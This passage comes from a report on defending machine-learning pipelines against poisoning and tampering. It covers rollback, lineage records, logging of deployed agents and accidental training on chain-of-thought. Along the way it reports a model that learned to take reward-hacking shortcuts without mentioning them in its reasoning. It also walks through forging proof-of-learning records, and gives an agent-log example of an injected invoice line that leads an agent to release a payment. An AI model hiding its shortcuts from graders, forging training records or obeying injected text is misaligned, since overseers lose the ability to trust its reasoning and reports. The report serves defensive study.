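| Checkpoints | Any later training that starts from an altered file | Hash computed at saving and stored elsewhere; storage access log | Latest matching checkpoint from before the intrusion |
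| Model registry | The choice of model that goes into service | Who approved which hash, and when | Previous approved version |
| Evaluation sandbox | Test questions, scores and any network open to the sandbox | Complete test inputs and outputs; outgoing connections | Rebuilt sandbox and an offline copy of the test set |
| Serving system | Customers' transactions and the model's answers | Requests, answers, model hash and changes to settings | Clean server with an approved model |
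| Outside vendors | Whatever the vendor's account opens; every file it supplies | The company's own log of that account; hash of each delivery | Earlier delivery, or another supplier |

In several rows, the record must be stored separately from the asset. If the company stores a checkpoint's hash in the same folder as the checkpoint, an intruder who replaces one can replace both. The sandbox row includes an offline test set for a similar reason. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, warns that comparing a model with reference data is useless if someone has poisoned the reference data too. The centre adds that a matching hash doesn't help if someone altered a vendor's dataset before publication.

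The safeguard in the labelling row is weaker than it looks. NCSC suggests dividing a dataset into segments so that no labeller has access to all of it. With ten contractors and equal segments, one dishonest contractor still controls 20,000 labels. If anything like the 250-document result holds for fraud models, that is more than an attacker needs. Segments do help with recovery, because if the company recorded who made each label, it can remove and redo a tenth of the labels instead of all of them.

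NCSC also notes that several models may be trained on the same dataset. A single bad entry in that dataset can therefore mean replacing several models, and lineage records are needed to identify them.

### Containment and rollback

Containment keeps an intruder who holds one asset from reaching the others. Suppose the fraud company runs all its programs under one service account, an account for software rather than for a person. An intruder who got in through a malicious package could use that account to read customer data, overwrite checkpoints and approve a model in the registry, so most of the table's rows could be merged into one.

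With separate credentials, the training job's account can read one version of the dataset and add new checkpoints, but it cannot overwrite old checkpoints or approve a model. Credentials should also expire quickly. PyPI warns that a thief can use a long-lived token long after a compromise the owner never detected, but has to use a short-lived one at once. Discovery often takes weeks, and expiry limits what a thief can do even before anyone knows of the theft.

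Segmentation places assets on separate machines or networks and permits few connections between them. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaffer's *April townhall updates* described moving the stages of LiteLLM's release process into isolated environments with fewer secrets, so that one compromised step would not expose the whole pipeline. On 21 October 2026, according to LiteLLM, that pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version. A valid signature shows which pipeline produced a file, so it did not help users once the intruder controlled the pipeline.

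LiteLLM's experience is evidence against relying on segmentation to keep intruders out, but weaker evidence against using it to contain them. Customers on the company's private enterprise release were unaffected, perhaps because of the separation and perhaps because the attacker had no interest in them. LiteLLM said on the first day that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent controls, but it later warned that parts of that day's account were wrong, so the claim may be unreliable.

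Restricting outgoing connections would have reduced the damage from the March attack, since the malware had to send the stolen credentials somewhere. Once a training job has its data and packages, it rarely needs the open internet, so the company can block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses. A blocked attempt is also easy to spot in the logs, because a training job has no reason to contact an unknown server. Limits on volume help only with large files. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would stretch the theft of a 16-gigabyte weights file to almost two days, but a password would still get out in a fraction of a second.

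The job still needs a source for its packages. Many companies keep an internal copy of the public package library, which is another asset that an intruder can reach from several places. A shared package repository was involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, so that the installer rejects anything else. The widely used command pip freeze records only the versions, so it does not give this protection. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a bundle of the program and the packages it needs) escaped the March attack because the image fixed the versions of its dependencies in advance. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version.

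Another measure that takes little effort is waiting before installing new releases. PyPI suggests telling the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. It quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours, and those of another package, telnyx, within four, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. Waiting also delays security fixes, though two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. The wait only helps if somebody else notices the malware in the meantime, so it would not protect against an attacker whose code stayed inactive for a week.

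Rollback returns the pipeline to a known-good state, and its steps must happen in the right order. The company first cuts off the intruder's access and replaces the credentials, so that the intruder can't undo the repair. It then restores the data and code, retrains the model, tests it and approves it. If staff replace only the model in the registry and leave the poisoned dataset in place, next week's retraining will restore the backdoor. During the repair, the company can serve an older approved model, though it will probably miss the newest kinds of fraud.

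All of this requires a saved version from before the intrusion. If the company keeps its last eight weekly versions, the oldest is at most 56 days old. If discovery delays average 60 days, as in the earlier illustration, at least one clean version survives in at most 61% of cases (1 − e^(−56/60)). Also keeping one version a month for a year raises this to more than 99% and requires only about a dozen extra copies.

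### An exercise that starts inside

Some cells in a table like this will be wrong, and rereading it seldom reveals which ones. The labelling tool may have stopped recording names after an update, or the stored machine image may no longer start. A variant of Microsoft's red-team exercises can expose such faults. The attackers begin with a foothold inside, and the defenders arrive later with only the logs.

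One or two people plant the event. They receive the access that an intruder would plausibly have, such as the credential of a training job that installed a malicious package. They might then change 250 labels, swap a checkpoint or approve an untested model. They record every action with its exact time and seal the list. A manager outside both teams keeps the list and instructions for undoing everything, because an abandoned exercise could otherwise leave a working backdoor in the product. Using a copy of the pipeline whose models cannot go into service is safer still.

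The organisers then wait, ideally for about as long as a real discovery might take, because a team that starts investigating the next morning will not find out that the relevant log disappears after 30 days. The second team then receives a vague report like those that start real investigations, for instance that payments with an odd reference code keep passing. It may search the logs but not question the planters or inspect the live machines. It has to establish when the tampering began, which account was responsible, what it affected and which saved state is clean, and then restore the pipeline.

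### Measuring the result

The organisers measure coverage by comparing the logs with the sealed list. If the planters took 12 actions and 9 of them appear in the logs, coverage is 75%. The investigators may find fewer, perhaps 7, and the organisers should report that number separately. They can address the three unlogged actions with more logging, and the two that were logged but overlooked with better search tools or more practice.

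Time to first answer runs from when the team receives the report until it first correctly answers a question the organisers fixed beforehand, such as which account made the change. The answer must match the sealed list. During the October incident, LiteLLM posted status updates within hours and published a corrected account two days later, leaving the mistaken versions up as a record. Early statements like these help customers who need to act, but an exercise that scored the first answer regardless of accuracy would encourage guessing.

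Successful restoration is the share of exercises in which the team returns the pipeline to a clean state within a set time. The organisers check that the restored files match the hashes recorded before the planting, and that the company has replaced every model trained on the altered data. Training the affected model further on clean data should not count as restoration, because in experiments by Souly and colleagues it weakened a backdoor only slowly and at an uneven rate.

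A few exercises can't show that misses are rare. To measure coverage, the company can instead use a script to trigger many small, harmless events, such as reading one file or changing one label, and check whether each left a log entry. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses among *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* = 100, this chance is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. So if all 100 randomly chosen events appear in the logs, the miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. This limit is close to 3 divided by *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. One miss among the 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%.

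The result applies only to the list from which the company drew its events, and only if the events are independent. If a script plants all 100 events on ten days, and a logging fault lasts a whole day when it occurs, the sample provides little more information than ten independent events would, and the limit is then about 26%.

A more awkward problem is that intruders do not choose their targets at random. Spread evenly over the nine assets in the table, 100 events give about 11 for each. If none of those 11 is missed, the miss rate on that asset could still be as high as 24%, and an intruder may well find the asset with the worst logging. To get below 3% for every asset separately, the company needs about 100 events per asset, or 900 in all, which is feasible with a script. Full exercises are too expensive to repeat on this scale, and five successful restorations out of five are still compatible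 with a failure rate as high as 45%. The exercises are useful mainly for uncovering specific faults.

### The cost to research speed

These measures slow people down. Suppose the fraud company has ten engineers, and each loses an hour a week to approvals, blocked connections and delayed packages. That is 480 hours over 48 working weeks. Two full exercises a year, at 80 hours each, raise the total to 640 hours, or $64,000 at $100 an hour. If a successful sabotage would cost $1.1 million, the amount ByteDance claimed in court, the measures pay for themselves when they cut the yearly chance of one by about six percentage points.

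That is a lot to ask if only losses from training sabotage count, and a small company would probably lose less than ByteDance did. But the same measures limit the damage from stolen credentials, which the package attacks of 2026 suggest are the more common problem, and rollback works just as well after an engineer deletes the wrong dataset. Individual measures also differ widely from the average. Lock files, separate accounts and monthly copies take some work to set up but very little of researchers' time afterwards. Requiring a second person to approve every experiment takes time every day, and researchers under pressure will look for ways around it.

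A company can reasonably let experiments run quickly if it is strict about what leaves the research environment. NCSC warns that starting development in a less secure environment can create weaknesses that are hard to remove when a product moves into service. To address this, the company can retrain the model in the protected pipeline from reviewed code and recorded data, instead of promoting a research checkpoint directly. Retraining may take a few hours for a small fraud model, but a second training run would be far too expensive for a large language model, so its developer has to protect the first run from the start.

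Even a research cluster should have some security controls. ByteDance said that the alleged tampering affected a research project but not its official projects, and it still sued over the wasted computing. Individual user accounts and an access log would help settle such a dispute, and researchers would hardly notice them.

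## Recording how a model was made

A developer needs records made during training to restore a clean model or to find every model affected by a poisoned dataset. The links between these records are usually the weak points. For example, a training job may refer to its data as "latest", and someone may have since replaced the file of that name.

### What to record during development

NCSC's principle 2.3, on the life cycle of models and datasets, lists details worth keeping about each version of a dataset, including how the developer collected the data, who maintains it and how many examples carry each label. The label counts can expose tampering. Suppose 2,000 of the fraud company's 200,000 weekly transactions are normally labelled "fraud". If only chance moved that number, it would typically vary by about 45 from week to week, so a drop of 250 would stand out. Real fraud fluctuates more than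 that, and a careful intruder could label 250 honest payments as fraud to keep the total steady, so a normal count is only weak evidence that the labels are intact.

NCSC also wants every dataset and model to have an owner, preferably someone who helped create it. A change history may show that an account altered 250 labels, but someone still has to know whether the team had planned to correct them.

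The usual record of the code is the commit, an identifier for one exact version in the project's history. Researchers often start jobs with edits they have not yet committed, so the launch program should save those edits too. It should also list the packages installed on the machine when the job starts, with their hashes, because the file that requests packages may allow several versions.

The configuration holds the settings of the run, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. It should include the random seed, the starting number for the program that generates the model's initial weights and shuffles the data. The order of the data should be recorded separately because it can rule out possible causes of a fault. For example, if a checkpoint from step 40,000 already misbehaves, a file first used in training at step 45,000 did not cause it.

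The record of each job launch needs to include the account, the time and the machines used. An investigator can then compare the list of jobs with the list of known models and look into any job that produced none of those models. Access records for the weights have to cover reading as well as writing, because stealing a copy of a file does not change its hash.

Each checkpoint needs a hash and a step number, and each evaluation result needs the hash of the checkpoint tested. An approval should name the person, the checkpoint's hash and the results that person had seen. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether a reviewer overlooked a bad result or never received it.

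### From a deployed model back to a data shard

Large datasets are usually split into files called shards. Suppose the fraud company keeps its 200,000 transactions in 40 shards of 5,000 and replaces the ten oldest every week. In late October, a customer reports that payments with an odd reference code keep passing. The table follows the lineage from one such payment, with hashes shortened to four characters.

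| Record | What it holds | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Serving log | On 20 October, model 4c1e passed a payment with the code | Model 4c1e |
| Model registry | The team lead approved 4c1e on 9 October; job 8812 produced it | Job 8812 |
| Job record | Commit, packages, settings, seed, starting weights and dataset list 77ab | Dataset list 77ab |
| Dataset list | The hashes of 40 shards; shard 17 is d09f | The previous week's list |
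| Previous list | Shard 17 was 61b2 and was not due for replacement | Change history of shard 17 |
| Change history | On 6 October at 02:14, the account "label-sync" changed 250 labels | Logins to that account |

This trail makes shard 17 a strong suspect but does not establish that it caused the fault. To test that, the company can put the old shard back, retrain with the same settings and see whether payments with the code still pass. It can also search every dataset list for d09f to find other models trained on the altered shard.

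A single missing link can end the search. Five links join the six records in the table. If each link is intact 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole trail is intact in only 77% of cases (0.95^5). If each link is intact 99% of the time, the figure rises to 95%. It is therefore worth having the launch program write the hashes automatically and block any job that lacks them.

A company also usually can't record what happened to a vendor's data before receiving it, only what arrived and when. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, lineage methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

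### Signatures and bills of materials

To sign a model, a developer computes a hash of each of its files and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are the ones signed with that secret key and that they haven't changed since. The check provides no evidence about how the developer trained the model, and it can't distinguish the developer from an intruder who controls the signing pipeline.

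Users should check the signature before they load the model, because some file formats can contain code that runs on loading. The Australian guidance recommends formats that cannot execute code and says they rarely have significant drawbacks.

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program. It is most useful when somebody announces that a package is malicious, because a company with hundreds of programs can search the lists instead of inspecting each machine. A machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM, extends the idea to models and datasets. NCSC describes it as a single document that developers can update.

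Either document is only a statement by whoever compiled it. A supplier can leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose, and a signature on the list shows who vouched for it but doesn't make it accurate. A buyer can fairly easily check a package list against the program itself, but has no comparable way to check a list of training datasets against a model's weights.

The Australian guidance suggests a stronger check called a reproducible build. The developer releases the components and instructions, and the user builds the model and compares its hash with the published one. This is excellent evidence for ordinary software, but a large neural network will often fail the check even when everyone is honest.

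### Why a second training run gives different weights

During training, computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which they combine the partial results can vary from run to run.

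Each difference is tiny, but it slightly alters the weights, which alters the next adjustment, and so on for the rest of the run. Changing the number of machines or the version of a mathematical library has a similar effect. Developers can force many operations into a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, and a small model trained on one machine with a fixed seed may then come out identical each time. Reinforcement learning runs are harder to reproduce, because the model chooses its words partly at random and its tools may return different results the next day.

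When the hashes of two training runs differ, the cause may be rounding or sabotage. An investigator can compare how the models behave, or rerun a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning, a scheme that verifies training by rerunning short parts of it. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings, the order of the data and hashes of the examples. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts the result if the recomputed weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. Short intervals keep rounding differences from building up. The scheme was meant to make forging such a record take at least as much work as training the model.

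Rui Zhang and colleagues (2022) forged records with less computation than training requires. They started from a finished model and invented a series of checkpoints leading to it, spaced so closely that neighbours differed by less than the tolerance. They then altered the training examples slightly so that when the verifier repeated a step, the weights barely moved and the verifier accepted it.

In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the scheme's inventors, showed that a forger could fool the verifier, which checked only the largest updates, by performing a few large updates honestly and inventing the small ones. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

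Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof of training data in 2023 as a method meant to verify which data produced a model. The trainer commits in advance to a random seed, which fixes the order of the data, and later gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the examples that supposedly came just before it, the record is probably false. The method caught the attacks then known against proof of learning.

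Small changes are much harder to catch than large ones. Suppose a verifier reruns 20 randomly chosen intervals out of 1,000. The chance of picking at least one forged interval is about 88% if an intruder forged 100 of them, but 2% if the intruder forged only one.

These schemes have a more basic limitation for assumed breach, because they are designed to catch a trainer who lies about the training. If an intruder poisons a dataset and the developer trains on it in good faith, the proof will still be valid. The records behind the proof remain useful, since an investigator can use the checkpoints and data order to rerun the suspicious part of the training.

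### What reinforcement learning rewarded

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run, in the form of transcripts. A hash of the original tasks therefore covers only part of what shaped the model. The transcripts also record the model's behaviour, and together with the scores they show which behaviour training encouraged.

Developers also need to keep the exact text the grader received, because it may differ from the transcript. For example, many developers try to hide the chain of thought from the grader, because a model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to stop writing it and cheat anyway.

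Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how this separation failed. A technical error exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward signal in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, or attempts. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

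Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random samples of the grader's exact input would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, provided the reader knows what to look for. With 8% of episodes affected, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92^100) of including at least one affected episode. For the smaller error, the chance is at most 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 samples.

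Redwood's other suggestion handles rare errors better. A program takes stored transcripts, changes only the chain of thought and reruns the grader. If the score moves by more than the grader's usual variation, the chain of thought was part of the grader's input. A developer can test millions of old transcripts this way, but only with a saved copy of the grader used at the time.

With Opus 4, the exposure seems to have had a different cause. Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to keep the chain of thought from the grader. A dated note of the decision is needed to show whether anyone intended a setting, because a configuration file records only the setting itself.

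OpenAI's staff discovered a similar problem by building an automatic detector and scanning earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the error did little harm. OpenAI had found no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and a general measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that measure unaffected.

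The reviewer's main doubt concerns rare behaviour. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and been penalised only when it did, the penalty would have affected 15 transcripts in a million (the review gives 150, apparently a slip). The model might have learned to stop mentioning it without either of OpenAI's measures changing. The published evidence does not rule this out, though the reviewer considers it unlikely and notes that OpenAI may already have read enough transcripts to do so.

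### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model. The damage was visible, and Google measured the effect. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

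During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the chain of thought, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period early in training, 112 of them silent and 888 mentioned. If the solution features track the true number of shortcuts, the model would take 1,260 in a similar period at the end, 459 of them silent and 801 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The much larger fall in vocabulary suggests that the model still admitted most shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words.

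Google analysed an existing training run, so the finding depended on what staff had kept. They needed both the reasoning and the solutions from early and late in training. If they had kept only the reasoning, they would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by 61% and might have taken this as an improvement. The solutions showed that the model was taking more shortcuts, but staff needed the reasoning to tell which ones it had not mentioned.

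They also needed to know what the grader could see and to have another run for comparison. After Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. That makes the penalty a much more likely cause than a general effect of long training. But this is only one comparison between small runs, and a larger model could respond more or less strongly.

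### Changes to the system prompt

A system prompt consists of standing instructions that the operator puts before each user's message. Changing it can alter a model's behaviour within seconds without changing the weights, so every hash in the model's lineage will still match.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised to add checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish the prompts on GitHub.

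Users noticed the change within hours. xAI said when it was made, which suggests that the company had some record of it. But xAI did not say who made it or how that person got around the review, and outsiders can't tell whether its logs contained those answers.

According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a February change to Grok's prompt that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. Grok's answers stayed milder after xAI removed those instructions. In tests that April, it no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training. To check this, an investigator would need the prompt, the hash of the weights and the other settings behind each answer.

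In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update elsewhere in the code rather than an unauthorised edit. According to its statement, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update added obsolete instructions to what Grok received and was live for 16 hours. Staff found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and testing what changed, a method called ablation. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

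A history of edits to the main prompt file could easily fail to show a fault like the one in July. Operators should therefore record the complete instructions as the model receives them, after every program has added its part. This takes little space, because they can store each distinct text once and put only its hash beside each answer.

They can also have a separate program compare that hash with the one a reviewer approved. It would flag an edit that bypassed review, as in May, and unexpected additions from other code, as in July. Prompts often contain the date or a user's name, so the comparison has to leave out the parts that are meant to vary.

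### Keeping everything or keeping a sample

For a very large model, the checkpoints take up most of the space. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer saves 500 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 200 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 100 terabytes in all. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the developer also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each parameter. Saving these can bring each checkpoint to about 1.4 terabytes and the total to 700 terabytes.

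At $20 per terabyte per month, the weights alone would cost $2,000 a month and the full versions $14,000. This is little compared with the cost of training such a model, but a laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments will not want to pay it for each one. Keeping the full version of every tenth checkpoint and only the weights of the others would cost about $3,200. An investigator could still test every checkpoint to find where a behaviour began, and could rerun any stretch of training from the nearest earlier full version. Each extra copy is another file that could be stolen, so the copies need the same protection as the released model.

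Text transcripts are cheap to store, even in large numbers. A hundred million transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, take up 20 terabytes and cost $400 a month to store, before compression. Screenshots and files returned by tools can multiply this cost. For text, privacy is a better reason than cost to discard data.

If a developer keeps only a sample, the right size depends on the question. Measuring a common behaviour takes few transcripts. To estimate a share like Google's 36.4% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 1,000 shortcuts. If one attempt in 20 contains a shortcut, the analyst needs about 20,000 transcripts from each period of interest.

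Sampling works less well for rare behaviour. In Redwood's example of 15 affected transcripts in a million, a run of 10 million attempts would contain 150. A 1% sample would hold one or two of these on average, with a 22% chance of holding none. That is too few to tell whether the behaviour faded during training.

A reasonable compromise is to keep every transcript from the last part of training, where Redwood Research thinks even a small error may matter, and a random sample of earlier transcripts from each task environment. Separate teams often build these environments, so a mistake may affect just one of them. For each discarded transcript, the developer can still keep the score, the grader's version and a hash. The developer should also record the sampling rule, or a later analyst may assume that behaviour missing from the archive never occurred.

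The final weights of a released model are worth keeping even when the developer has thorough evaluation results, because researchers keep inventing new tests. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

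## Recording what a deployed model receives, writes and does

An investigator needs records from the system that served a released model, as well as its saved weights, because the weights do not show what the model did for a particular customer on a given day.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that an incident usually has a chain of causes. For example, a weak system prompt may leave an agent open to manipulation, a web page may contain malicious instructions, and the agent may then misread what its user wanted. To test such explanations, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Because companies contribute to public incident databases voluntarily, these databases rarely include a chain of thought or other sensitive material, and investigators have to rely on the operator's own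 records for it.

### A record of one request

Suppose the fraud company also runs an assistant for merchants, built on a large language model. A merchant attaches an invoice and asks why the company blocked a payment. The table shows a usable record of that request, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | r-7731; 3 November 2026, 10:14:02.3 UTC | Which entries in other logs belong to this request? |
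| Account and session | Merchant 2208, session 51 | Who sent it, and what else did they ask? |
| Model and system prompt | Weights 9e0b, prompt c4d2 | Which version answered, and who else used it? |
| Input | Question about payment 60417; invoice 7f13 | What did the merchant send? |
| Retrieved documents | Payment rules, version 12, as the model received them | What else did the model read? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2; limit of 800 tokens | Would the model probably do the same again? |
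| Output | Full text, with any chain of thought and tool calls | What did the model write? |
| Safety filters | Injection filter, version 3, ran; score 0.31, limit 0.50 | Did the filter run, and why did it pass the request? |

The temperature, one of the sampling settings, controls how often the model picks a less likely token. An investigator who has the complete input and the settings can rerun the request. If the assistant releases the payment in 40 of 50 reruns, but in none of 50 after the investigator deletes one sentence from the invoice, that sentence very probably caused the release. If the assistant releases the payment in only one of 50 reruns, the investigator will need many more reruns to find the cause.

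When a model retrieves a document, the operator has to keep the text the model received and not just a link, since someone may edit the page later. That text may be shorter than what the tool returned. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding, the code connecting the model to its tools, does not pass on all the error messages. An investigator who saw only the tool's full output would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored messages it never received.

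The filter's log entry needs to include its version and score even when the filter takes no action. If these are left blank, nobody can tell a request that passed the filter from one that the filter never examined.

### A record of an agent's actions

If the assistant can act on the merchant's behalf, the operator also needs a log line for each action. In this example, agent A1 handles the request and starts a second agent, A2, to read the invoice.

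| Time | Agent | Tool call | Result | Credential | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:03.1 | A1 | Look up payment 60417 | Blocked; recipient's bank account is new | Read payments | Not needed |
| 10:14:04.0 | A1 | Start A2 with invoice 7f13 | A2 running | Start agents | Not needed |
| 10:14:05.6 | A2 (parent A1) | Open invoice 7f13 | Text includes "account verified by staff" | Read files | Not needed |
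| 10:14:12.4 | A1 | Release payment 60417 | Released | Change payments | Employee 17; asked 10:14:09.0, agreed 10:14:12.1 |

The results show that the claim of verification came from the merchant's own invoice. The parent field connects A2's reading of the invoice to A1's release of the payment. Without it, the two actions would look like the work of unrelated agents. The credential column names the permission each agent used, so an investigator can ask why a question-answering assistant had permission to change payments. The log should name the credential but never contain the secret itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use it.

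Employee 17 approved the release in 3.1 seconds, probably without checking anything. A log with only a single start time for the whole run would not have shown how fast the approval was, and the run would have been hard to match with the bank's records. Missing times for individual actions caused the same matching problem in the July 2026 Hugging Face investigation. The operator should also keep whatever the approval screen displayed. If the screen displayed only A1's summary, most of the blame belongs to the design of the approval step.

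International guidance on agents from 2026 calls for much the same record, and adds the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Under this guidance, the agent's developer builds the logging, the company that deploys the agent configures and protects it, and whoever runs the layer coordinating several agents keeps their records consistent. This last duty is easy to neglect when the agents belong to different companies. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act is less specific about what to record, and requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime.

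### Where to capture the record

An operator can record an agent's activity in several places. The agent's code usually runs in a container, an isolated software environment. Its requests to the model may pass through a gateway, a server that forwards them and can keep a copy.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the container | Commands, changed files, started programs | Effects on outside systems; anything after an agent disables the recorder |
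| At the tool | The action performed and its result | The model's reasons; actions by other routes |
| At the gateway | Inputs, outputs, requested tool calls and the results returned to the model | What the tool really did; requests that bypass the gateway |
| At the network edge | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Contents of encrypted traffic; actions that stay inside |

Suppose an agent writes a short script that contacts a website 500 times, and runs it with one tool call. The gateway log will contain the script and one request to run it. The network log will contain 500 connections, probably without their contents. An investigator who counted actions from the gateway log alone would count one instead of 500. With only the network log, the investigator would not know what the agent was trying to do.

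If entries in different logs carry the same request number, the operator can also estimate how many calls are missing from both, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the tool log contains 900 calls, the gateway log contains 950, and 870 appear in both. The gateway log contains 870 of the tool log's 900 calls, which suggests that it records about 97% of all calls. If the two logs miss calls independently, the true total is about 900 × 950 / 870, or 983. Together the logs contain 980 different calls, so about three are missing from both.

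That estimate is probably too low because the misses are not independent. A script that contacts an outside service directly may appear in neither log. The network log provides a check, because a connection without a matching tool call needs an explanation.

### How much content to keep

The smallest useful log records metadata such as times, accounts, model versions and token counts, but not the text. This metadata can reveal a stolen key, but not the sentence in an invoice that misled an agent. If the log also stores a hash of each answer the assistant gives, the company can check whether a copy produced by the merchant matches what it sent. The hash cannot restore the text if nobody kept a copy, and it does not help in searching for similar wording.

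Randomly sampling requests saves space but leaves gaps in sessions. An operator that keeps 90% of requests at random will have a complete record of only about 12% of sessions with 20 requests (0.9^20). An operator that has to sample should therefore keep or discard whole sessions.

Logging every request from an agent in full can store far more text than the conversation contains, because a typical agent sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the requests total about 5 million tokens, while the final transcript has 100,000. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash, as with system prompts, cuts the volume by a factor of about 50.

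An operator can search past interactions with a new safety filter only if it has kept their full content. That content is worth keeping for agents that can change outside systems, but prompts often contain private information, which limits how long and how widely an operator should keep them.

### What common tools record by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model, and their status is still "Development". *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents, and the fields listed in the project's *Gen AI* include an agent's identifier, name and description. Shared names help investigators combine logs from several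 companies' software.

The usual setup does not record the text of prompts and answers, however. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes in its sample code that developers must switch this capture on. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, also describes the content as optional. It considers the main fields for chat mature enough for production dashboards, but says the conventions for agents are still evolving. A team that accepts the defaults will get model names, token counts and response times. These are enough to check speed and cost, but are of little use for investigating a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads.

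Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that gives customers access to many companies' models, does not log requests until the customer turns logging on. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each entry then includes the time, account, model, request number, inputs, outputs and token counts. It also records the identity that made the request and a session name, so an operator can tell agents apart by giving each its own session. AWS fills in every field except an optional set of labels, which the caller supplies and could get wrong or falsify.

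The log has gaps even when it is turned on. The setting applies to one account in one geographical region, so a thief with a stolen credential might use a region where nobody enabled it. The log covers calls through one Bedrock address, bedrock-runtime, but not the same kinds of calls through another, bedrock-mantle. Inputs or outputs above 100 kilobytes go into separate files in Amazon's S3 storage service.

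At four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes is about 25,000 tokens, and the agent in the storage example would pass that limit after 25 of its 100 steps. An operator who sends the log only to CloudWatch, Amazon's log viewer, and sets no S3 location would lack the contents of most of the run. Irregular found that serious incidents usually happened late in a run, so the missing steps could easily include one.

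### Missing entries in Microsoft's Copilot logs

A documented log can also fail without anyone turning it off. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's files. The audit log should record each time it reads a file for an employee. On 4 July 2025, someone at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that some entries were missing.

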